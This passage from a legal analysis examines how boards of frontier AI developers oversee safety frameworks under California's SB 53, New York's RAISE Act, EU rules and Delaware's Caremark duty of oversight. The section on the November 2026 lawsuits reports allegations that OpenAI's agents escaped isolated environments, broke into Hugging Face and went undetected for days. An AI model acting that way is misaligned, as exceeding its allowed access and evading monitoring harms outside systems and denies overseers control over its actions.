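Anthropic's publication rule already requires roughly the same disclosure of changes to the text as section 406, and sooner. The larger gap is in disclosing when a company departs from its framework without changing the text. If a staff report of noncompliance proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic commits to notify its board promptly, but says only that it "may" notify the public. The public may not learn of a change in Anthropic's safeguards until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. OpenAI promises to investigate and correct violations of its Preparedness Framework, but sets no deadline for acknowledging any use of its clause about rivals.

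A rule modeled on the one for ethics codes would require the board, or a committee of it, to approve any material departure, and would require the company to publish the departure and the reason for it within days. A known breach that nobody corrects would count as a departure. To address problems that have come up here, the rule would also bar executives from voting on changes they proposed, and require the company to publish the directors' vote, any advice from a body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at least a yearly count of the proposals that the board rejected or sent back. Directors might speak less freely as a result, and executives might sound them out in private to keep the count low, so the figure would need cautious reading, but it would still give outsiders more information than they have now.

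No such rule would solve the drafting problem, because a company that writes a loose framework rarely has to depart from it. Before version 3.0, Anthropic would have broken its policy, or had to invoke the exception, if it released a model whose absolute risk it considered unacceptable. Now it can release that model without a waiver if it publishes a Risk Report explaining why the benefits justify the risk. Disclosure of waivers would constrain a developer only if someone else set the minimum commitments its framework must contain.

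## Do AI safety laws require a board to approve the framework?

Neither California nor New York requires a board to approve a developer's safety framework, and neither does the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. The company decides who approves it. These rules still matter to boards because California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so whoever can change a framework can change the company's legal obligations.

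### California's SB 53

California legislated first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

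SB 53 requires a covered developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of model weights. The legislature chose the subjects but left nearly all the content to the developer. For instance, a developer must explain how it defines its capability thresholds but may choose the thresholds itself.

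SB 53 does not require a company's board to approve its framework, though the company may disclose such approval. One of the ten subjects the framework must address is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could cover it by describing a board committee, a single safety officer or an internal audit team. Another subject is how the company revisits and updates the framework. A company would naturally mention board approval of changes there, but if its board has no role, it does not have to explain why.

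However, once a company writes a board-approval rule into its SB 53 framework, the rule becomes legally binding. Executives who changed the framework without the required vote would violate the statute by failing to comply with the framework. The same applies to weaker commitments, such as OpenAI's commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework to present material updates to its Safety and Security Committee. Skipping that step could expose the company to a penalty.

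SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the revised framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law does not define "material", and it does not require directors to see either document before it is published.

SB 53 does mention directors in its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The act therefore requires companies to tell directors about reported dangers, but it gives directors no say over the framework meant to prevent them.

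Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on severity and go up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, even for a company that only just counts as large.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

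The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains the same duty to follow a published framework, phrase about internal governance practices and 30-day rule for material changes. It does not mention boards or directors, and it does not require quarterly reports to directors, as California does.

New York could add requirements without a new statute. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication duties. It could presumably ask developers to state who approved each version of a framework. Its power to require a board vote is more doubtful, because the legislature specified powers over disclosure and did not mention corporate governance.

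Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The act otherwise closely follows the earlier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does not list a board vote among the act's three main additions, which are the audit, stronger internal reporting by whistleblowers, and a bar on local AI regulation. The audits could still help where a company has promised a board vote, because an auditor checking compliance with the framework would presumably ask to see the board's resolution.

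### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to giving the board a role. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

Signatories to the Code must allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the levels of their organization. Oversight belongs to the "management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company would usually mean the board, or to another suitable independent body. Executives and operational teams are responsible for managing the risks. The Code does not require the overseeing body to approve the framework's text.

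A signatory also chooses who confirms updates to its framework. It describes in the framework how it will update the document and confirm the new version, then gives the EU's AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

The Code may explain the wording of OpenAI's update clause, under which directors receive material changes "for oversight". OpenAI assigns systemic risk oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. The company promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the Code, but it does not promise that the Irish directors will vote on the plan or on the framework.

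### What Congress has considered

Congress has considered proposals for closer scrutiny of governance. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have developers hire verification organizations, licensed through a federal agency, to check their compliance twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft is otherwise very similar to the state laws on frameworks.

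The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a fuller bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, followed in July. It would require developers to publish and follow a framework much like California's, and its framework provisions do not require a board vote. But the bill would subject a company's governance to outside judgment in three ways.

An annual audit would assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for the framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to report on them at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's governance were adequate, and could recommend corrections. A verifier who thought executives had too much discretion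 could recommend that the board approve the framework. The company could refuse, but it would have to explain its response within 14 days, and the verifier's opinion of that response would go to the Commerce Department.

The third way is potentially the strongest. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. Those requirements would have to address internal governance, so the under secretary could try to make board approval compulsory across the industry. They could also address the drafting problem that California left open, since a developer could no longer comply simply by following a loose framework of its own. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

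### The two-document problem

Anthropic and OpenAI each use one document to set out their own approach to the worst risks and another to satisfy regulators, so the document a board approves may not be the legally enforceable one.

Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary framework" and addresses the requirements of SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", to keep the policy focused on the measures Anthropic considers most important. The policy also uses the term catastrophe for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, which are far more severe than the harms SB 53 covers.

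It is unclear who approves Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53. The board-vote requirement applies to changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the policy's governance section does not assign approval of the compliance documents to anyone. The board may well approve those too, or Anthropic may leave them to its lawyers. The board's control over the policy therefore may not extend to the compliance framework, which is the document California can enforce.

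If management controls the compliance framework, executives could loosen a legally binding threshold without a board vote, as long as they published the change and a reason within 30 days. Anthropic also promises in its board-approved policy to delay development under certain conditions if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Unless the compliance framework contains the same commitment, the company could break that promise without violating its SB 53 framework.

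The contrast is smaller at OpenAI, whose directors do not have to approve either of its documents. The two documents are also linked. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company decides on deployment. An attorney general could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the enforceable framework, and OpenAI could reply that the reference only points to further reading.

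OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53, but the directors who see material updates belong to OpenAI's foundation and the Irish subsidiary. The board of OpenAI Group PBC, the Delaware corporation that runs the business, has no stated role in the procedure.

SB 53 may still apply to some extent to a policy that a developer calls voluntary. The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition. A developer would answer that it has to publish and follow only one framework and has identified it.

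The ban on misleading statements is a firmer basis for enforcement. It covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance framework. A company that claimed in a voluntary policy to be using a safeguard it had already dropped could be liable, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would be harder to show that a broken promise violated the ban, because the company may have meant to keep it.

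### When a departure becomes a breach of law

Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework mostly risked its reputation. Now the attorney general can also seek a penalty. The penalty is small, but directors may not knowingly let a company break the law for profit, and a breach of law supports an oversight claim more strongly than a business risk that turned out badly.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that SB 53 has made AI safety a matter of statutory compliance for the boards of the developers it covers. The article adds that a violation would be one fact among several in a suit against directors and would not by itself prove bad faith. In its view, a board whose lawyers never explained the new obligations has a governance problem, while a board that knew of the obligations and ignored them also has a problem of bad faith.

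On that reasoning, directors need to know which document is binding, because a board could study every revision of a voluntary policy without reading the framework that the attorney general can enforce.

A company can avoid breaching its framework by amending it before it acts. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change, so an executive with the power to amend could loosen a rule on Monday, rely on the looser version on Tuesday and tell the public a month later. To outsiders, this would look much like a breach that the company had covered up afterward. Requiring a board vote would make this harder to do, because the minutes would record when the rule changed and what reason the directors heard. This may be the most practical benefit of board approval under the California law.

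Enforcement also encourages companies to write vague commitments. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, a commitment that would be very hard to break. Directors who had to approve such a text could insist on firmer wording, or they could prefer the vague version if they were worried about their own exposure.

### The November 2026 lawsuits

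Two lawsuits filed in California in November 2026 will test what legal effect developers' statements about safety have. Neither case had a ruling on the merits by early December, so the claims below are allegations.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on November 12. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not fully understand or reliably control. Much of the opening argument relies on the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's registration document that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

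The plaintiffs use these statements to show that the companies knew of the danger. A developer that has been candid about catastrophic risk will find it difficult to argue later that nobody saw the harm coming. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and want a court to bar further development of their most advanced models. They also argue that no industry has the right to regulate its own development of dangerous products. If a court accepted that, it would matter little whether a board or a chief executive had approved the framework. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

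California's unfair-competition law could also let private plaintiffs sue over breaches of SB 53. The state's courts have long allowed claims under that law based on breaches of other statutes. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the act preserves existing rights and remedies, so a plaintiff might argue that a developer's departure from its framework justifies a court order. The plaintiff would normally have to show a loss of money or property. New York's legislature, by contrast, provided that nothing in the RAISE Act creates a private right to sue.

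California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported that the suit concerns a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which is different from alleging that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework.

A claim of the second kind would have some advantages for the state. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in at a website might not qualify on that ground. Failure to follow a framework is a violation whether or not anyone is hurt. In the Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack, OpenAI said it ran models in isolated environments, restricted outgoing connections by default, and monitored its environments continuously.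 The nonprofits allege that hundreds of agents escaped from supposedly protected environments to the open internet, and that OpenAI did not discover the attack until days later. If those allegations are true, a court could compare them with the published text. OpenAI could answer that a default allows exceptions, and that it wrote the passage mainly about protecting its models from theft.

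## What does Delaware's duty of oversight demand of directors?

The duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, but the effort does not have to succeed. The California lawsuits seek to hold companies responsible, but a stockholder who wants directors to compensate the company for a disaster must usually show that the directors breached this duty. Judges have developed the duty case by case since 1996.

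### Caremark and the reporting system

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. Federal law barred the company from paying anyone to refer patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the government's health insurance programs. Caremark paid doctors, some of whom sent it patients, but described the payments as fees for consulting, research and monitoring patients. In August 1994 a federal grand jury charged the company with paying a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to induce him to distribute a growth hormone it marketed. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines and repayments came to about $250 million.

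Stockholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees responsible. The two sides settled, and Chancellor Allen had to decide whether the terms were fair to the company. He approved the settlement in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) because he thought the claims were very weak. Lawyers had advised the directors that the contracts were lawful, an outside auditor had found no material weakness in the company's controls, and management had repeatedly revised its guide to dealing with doctors.

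Although he did not need to, Allen also reconsidered a 1963 ruling, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*. The Delaware Supreme Court had held there that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read this to mean only that directors may assume their employees are honest. He reasoned that they still had to make sure important information would reach them, because a board cannot supervise a company without it. He added that any sensible director would take into account the federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, which raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that had programs to detect it.

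Directors must therefore try in good faith to assure themselves that the company has an adequate system for reporting information to senior managers and the board. Allen left the details to the directors' business judgment and accepted that no system would catch every violation. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith. He called oversight liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and judges have quoted the phrase ever since.

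### Stone v. Ritter and the two routes to liability

Allen, a trial court judge, treated oversight as part of the duty of care. Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* but moved oversight to the duty of loyalty. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank holding company that had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties to resolve investigations under the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006) recounts that stockholders sued fifteen current and former directors and that the Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal.

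The court recognized two routes to liability:

1. The directors "utterly failed" to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. The directors had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

Lawyers call the first kind of claim an information-systems claim. They call the second a red-flags claim because plaintiffs usually try to prove it by pointing to warnings that directors ignored. Both require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* points out that after *Stone* directors can breach the duty of loyalty without gaining anything for themselves.

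Most claims fail because stockholders must prove bad faith. Suppose directors receive a safety report every quarter, read it carelessly and miss an obvious danger. They may have been grossly negligent, but they are not liable for a failure of oversight unless they knew they were neglecting their job. Few directors would put such knowledge in writing, and stockholders usually have to find evidence of it before they can question anyone under oath. The disaster itself is weak evidence of bad faith. The Supreme Court held that, where there were no red flags, judges should look at what directors did to assure a reasonable reporting system and not second-guess them because employees later caused harm (Gibson Dunn, 2006).

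An exculpation clause in a company's charter covers only carelessness, so it does not protect directors once a plaintiff has proved an oversight claim, which requires bad faith. If oversight had remained part of the duty of care, the clause would have blocked almost every oversight claim for damages. *Stone* made these claims harder to prove but ensured that a plaintiff who proved one could recover damages.

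### Marchand and the board with no system of its own

For more than a decade after *Stone*, a claim that directors had failed to set up information systems looked nearly impossible to win, since almost any company has some controls. The Delaware Supreme Court changed that in June 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries and a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that Blue Bell, a privately held company, recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff.

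The trial judge dismissed the stockholder's suit. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick summarized his reasoning in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), a later oversight case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and an independent safety auditor, and its chief executive and vice president of plant operations reported regularly to the board. The judge concluded that the stockholder's real complaint was that the controls had worked badly, not that the company had none.

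The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in an opinion by Chief Justice Leo Strine, which Atkins and Lockwood discuss in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell's controls served its managers, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety to directors, so directors heard about it only when managers chose to raise it. The court held that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable board-level system to monitor the company's central compliance risks, and it described food safety at an ice cream company as "mission critical".

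Directors kept wide discretion over the design of the oversight system. But after *Marchand*, they could no longer defend themselves merely by pointing to controls lower down in the company or to discussions of whatever the chief executive raised at board meetings.

### Warnings that reach the board

Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery considered a claim against the directors of the drug developer Clovis Oncology, who had received much more information than the board in *Marchand*. Nelson (2019), in *Caremark claim over flawed drug trial can proceed*, describes the stockholders' claim that the directors ignored red flags about the company's drug trial and let it publish inflated results. Clovis had a board committee overseeing compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules, and the directors reviewed detailed information about the trial at each meeting. The information-systems claim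 therefore failed, but the red-flags claim survived because the same reports suggested that the directors knew what was wrong. The court added that a board must exercise oversight more rigorously when outside regulations govern the company's mission-critical operations.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim. One alleged red flag was the first crash. The directors had received news reports about the crash and its causes, and according to their minutes, they discussed it but decided against an internal investigation.

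The parties settled two months later. The company received $237.5 million and committed to the governance reforms that Zurn described in her second Boeing opinion, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, counts this among the largest derivative settlements ever. The settlement shows how much a claim can be worth once it survives a motion to dismiss, though it is not a finding of bad faith.

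In 2023 the Court of Chancery confirmed that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight. McDonald's stockholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so officers must make a good-faith effort to see that it is gathered and passed on. The duty generally extends only to an officer's own area. For example, the chief financial officer, not the head of sales, is responsible for financial reporting systems. An officer who sees a red flag must deal with it or report it to a more senior officer or the board.

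Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors in a second ruling that year. He held that the business judgment rule protects directors' response to a red flag unless a plaintiff can rebut the presumption that they acted loyally and in good faith. Boeing's directors benefited from this principle when stockholders sued them again.

### The second Boeing case

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing before it blew off.

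The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets from the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. To repair them, Boeing's workers had to remove four bolts and open the door plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. After the repair, the workers closed the plug, but they did not put the bolts back, record that they had removed them or have anyone inspect the work.

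The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 planes within hours. It later limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 planes a month and identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance in an audit. In 2021, Boeing had agreed to improve compliance to resolve a criminal charge connected with the earlier crashes. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached that agreement, but a federal judge wrote that it was not clear exactly what Boeing had done to breach it.

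Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes their theory that liability should be stiffer when a company misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. Zurn dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. She had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court but returned to the Court of Chancery to hear the case.

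#### What Boeing's directors had set up

Boeing's oversight had changed a great deal since the crashes. The board now had an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, manufacturing and aviation, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. A new internal safety organization reported to the committee and to Boeing's chief engineer. Boeing had also separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

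One of the committee's regular reports tracked safety and quality risks and the work to reduce them. Another covered recent accidents and their causes, and was meant to alert directors to a significant incident within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. Others covered a program for employees to raise concerns, and problems that needed special attention, such as the amount of defective work that had to be redone. A separate audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

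The board's safety committee also met within a day of the accident and twice more the following week, and some of its members took part in an inspection of the Renton factory on January 18.

#### Why the alleged red flags failed

The pension funds had obtained many of these reports before suing and recited them over 95 pages of their complaint. They argued that nearly every update about manufacturing problems was a red flag. Zurn agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and she thought the funds' argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

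She held that a red flag must show directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, so clearly that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. It must also point to misconduct similar to what eventually caused the harm. She found that none of the alleged warnings qualified as red flags.

| Alleged red flag | What directors had learned | Why Zurn rejected it |
|---|---|---|
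| Inexperienced workers, defective supplies and work done out of order | Boeing had lost experienced staff in the pandemic, and parts from Spirit needed repairs | These were general business risks, not signs of illegality |
| Missing records of removed parts | The FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action | The funds did not show that directors knew what the letters and notices concerned |
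| Workers certifying steps incorrectly, known as stamping | The problem had continued at a steady level from 2021 to 2023 | Management was working on it, and the reports did not call for board action |
| Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against staff in a safety unit | Regular reports described each problem | The funds did not show that any of them contributed to the accident |

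The missing records are closest to what went wrong in Renton, where workers had not documented the removal of the bolts. The funds cited a plea agreement to show what the FAA's notices were about, because it mentioned FAA actions over Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn refused to infer what directors knew before the accident from a document written after it.

Zurn's treatment of stamping is more open to question. Incorrect certification was a compliance problem, and in 2023 management told directors that its efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. A stricter judge might have asked why the board did not step in. Zurn emphasized that management had studied the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified instructions. In her view, the directors saw a continuing risk that managers were addressing, and a flawed attempt to fix a problem is very different from consciously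 ignoring it.

The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They relied on a case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. The funds did not allege that the targets themselves were illegal, and their own complaint showed that Boeing had delayed increases in production when defects or regulators required it. For example, management had aimed to reach 38 planes a month by the end of 2022, but in December 2022 it expected to reach that rate by the middle of 2023.

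#### Why the case ended so early

The suit failed before trial. Because the funds were suing on Boeing's behalf without first asking its board to act, they had to allege specific facts suggesting that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and so could not judge the claim fairly. The funds did not meet this requirement because they had not credibly alleged bad faith. The claims against Boeing's officers and the claims over directors' and officers' pay also failed, because the board could decide whether to pursue them. Zurn therefore did not have to examine separately whether an officer had breached the duty recognized in the McDonald's case.

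The funds also had limited evidence. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel) reports that the funds wanted documents Boeing had already produced in a related federal lawsuit. Zurn ruled that, at this stage, they had to rely on the corporate records that stockholders can request by law. These records are good evidence of what a board formally received, but they may contain much less about what managers said to each other.

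In December 2024, a federal judge had declined to dismiss claims that Boeing misled investors about its safety oversight, but this did not help the funds either. Zurn pointed out that those claims concerned the company's disclosures, while the case before her concerned the oversight itself. The federal judge had also not explained in detail why the allegations of bad intent were sufficient.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads it as reaffirming that liability depends on bad faith. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Boeing's lawyers Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley stress the value of detailed records that show an engaged board. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read it as taking a narrower view of the duty than other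 recent cases.

Yim and his colleagues contrast the Boeing case with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which McCormick allowed a claim to proceed. The bank's directors had not ignored the warnings they received, but they allegedly took a year and a half to stop an illegal practice while they looked for a way to replace the revenue. McCormick found that this could support an inference of bad faith. Yim and his colleagues consider the deliberate delay a critical difference between the cases. If they are right, a board may respond slowly and imperfectly to a known violation, but it may not prolong the violation to protect revenue.

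### Teligent, where the company itself sued

Teligent, a New Jersey maker of generic drugs, had almost none of the oversight that protected Boeing's directors. It needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval to make its products, yet its board had no committee responsible for FDA compliance. The subject does not appear in the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings between 2017 and 2021.

FDA inspectors visited Teligent's main laboratory in September 2016 and found possible violations. The directors met less than a week later. Before the meeting, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, suggested showing them a slide about the inspection, but the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, advised against it and wrote that they needed to be "aligned on what we say." The minutes do not record a discussion of FDA problems until more than a year later, when Grenfell-Gardner told directors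 that he did not expect the problems to affect future approvals.

Conditions worsened. Before a 2019 inspection, Grenfell-Gardner and a manager emailed about closing off part of a plant, and the manager wrote that they did not have "enough lipstick for that pig." Some employees had never seen the FDA's manufacturing rules. In November 2019 the agency warned Teligent of significant violations, and in October 2021 the company filed for bankruptcy.

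The bankruptcy court appointed Alfred Giuliano as plan administrator and sole director of Teligent's successor. A stockholder had already brought a derivative suit, which Giuliano took over and turned into a direct suit by the company against its former directors and officers. This gave him three advantages over the pension funds in the Boeing case.

The plaintiff did not have to show that a board was unfit to decide whether to sue, because the company had already decided to sue. His complaint had to meet only the ordinary test, under which a case can proceed if the plaintiff could conceivably win, assuming the facts alleged are true. He also had complete access to Teligent's records, including the managers' emails. McCormick wrote that, given these advantages, it "should be no surprise" that most of the defendants failed to have the case dismissed.

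In September 2025 McCormick allowed the information-systems claim against the directors to proceed. The board had no committee, reporting procedure or training program for the company's central legal risk, and she thought this was about as close to an utter failure as a case could get. The directors argued that managers had told them about FDA letters. She replied that this showed only that managers could report problems when they chose to, the same arrangement the Supreme Court had found inadequate at Blue Bell.

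The red-flags claim against the same directors failed. The less the board had done to obtain information, the harder it was to infer that directors had understood the danger and ignored it. Managers had decided what to tell the directors and how to present it, and Giuliano had the managers' emails but not the directors' own communications. A plaintiff who proves that a board failed to seek information can therefore weaken their own red-flags claim about the same events.

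By contrast, officers Grenfell-Gardner and Richardson knew of the warnings and allegedly failed to pass them on, so the claim against them survived. McCormick dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer because FDA compliance was not ordinarily his responsibility. Bonadurer (2026) concludes in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* that officers may face oversight liability where compliance falls squarely within their roles.

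The case against Teligent's directors is still undecided. They asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that the company's own documents showed they had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system. On August 21, 2026, eight days after the Boeing decision, McCormick refused permission on that argument in a further ruling in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026), because the facts were in dispute. She let them seek judgment without a trial only on the argument that some claims came too late.

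Giuliano's procedural advantages may explain some of the difference in results, but the two boards had also behaved very differently. With the same access, Boeing's funds might have found damaging emails, but they would still have had to explain away a committee that met about every six weeks to discuss safety. A Teligent stockholder without the emails could still have pointed to 30 sets of minutes that never mentioned the FDA's rules.

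### How often oversight claims survive

Lawyers' counts suggest that plaintiffs' chances improved after *Marchand*. According to Legal Dive, virtually no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss between the *Caremark* decision in 1996 and 2019, and a handful have since. Ryan Philp of the law firm Hogan Lovells told the publication that stockholders were making better use of company records obtained before suing. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) reports that Delaware courts refused to dismiss claims in four of the nine oversight opinions that followed *Marchand*.

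Four out of nine is a high rate for such a difficult claim, but nine opinions are too few to establish the next plaintiff's odds. The count also stops in November 2022. In 2023, Aneiros and Woody wrote that directors' long-standing protection had begun to wane. A year later, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein asked in *2024 Caremark Developments* whether the court's approach had shifted. Since then, claims have survived at Regions Bank and Teligent and failed at Boeing.

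When a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the court has decided only that the allegations, if true, might amount to bad faith. The plaintiff must still prove them or negotiate a settlement. Delaware courts review whether directors tried to oversee the company's central risks, and rarely whether they succeeded.

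## Does the duty of oversight reach AI safety?

The duty of oversight probably covers AI safety when a developer breaks a law meant to protect the public. It is much less certain that the duty covers dangerous but lawful conduct. *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) reported in June that no final Delaware decision had applied the duty to a failure of AI governance, and none is known to have followed by early December.

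Most of the companies in the claims that survived, such as Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent, had allegedly broken detailed safety rules. Delaware judges are far more reluctant to blame directors when a company loses money on a lawful risk or is the victim of someone else's crime. An AI developer could cause a disaster without clearly breaking any law, so its directors' liability would depend heavily on how judges distinguish these two kinds of case.

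### Citigroup and lawful risk

The leading case on lawful risk came out of the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. When the housing market fell, the bank wrote down these assets by tens of billions of dollars. Stockholders sued its directors and officers for failing to monitor the risk.

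Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009). According to his opinion, the bank had a board committee responsible for risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The red flags the stockholders cited were mostly public news: a 2005 column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of subprime lenders, and cuts in the ratings of mortgage bonds. Chandler found that these showed a worsening market but not wrongdoing inside Citigroup.

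Chandler had reasons beyond the weak evidence. A bank earns its returns by taking risks, so deciding how much risk to take is the core of its directors' job. A judge who knows the outcome can't reliably tell a bad decision from an unlucky one. Chandler added that if directors were liable for not foreseeing the crash, stockholders could also sue them for not profiting from it. He called monitoring business risk "fundamentally different" from watching for fraud or crime, and held that even catastrophic losses are not evidence of misconduct.

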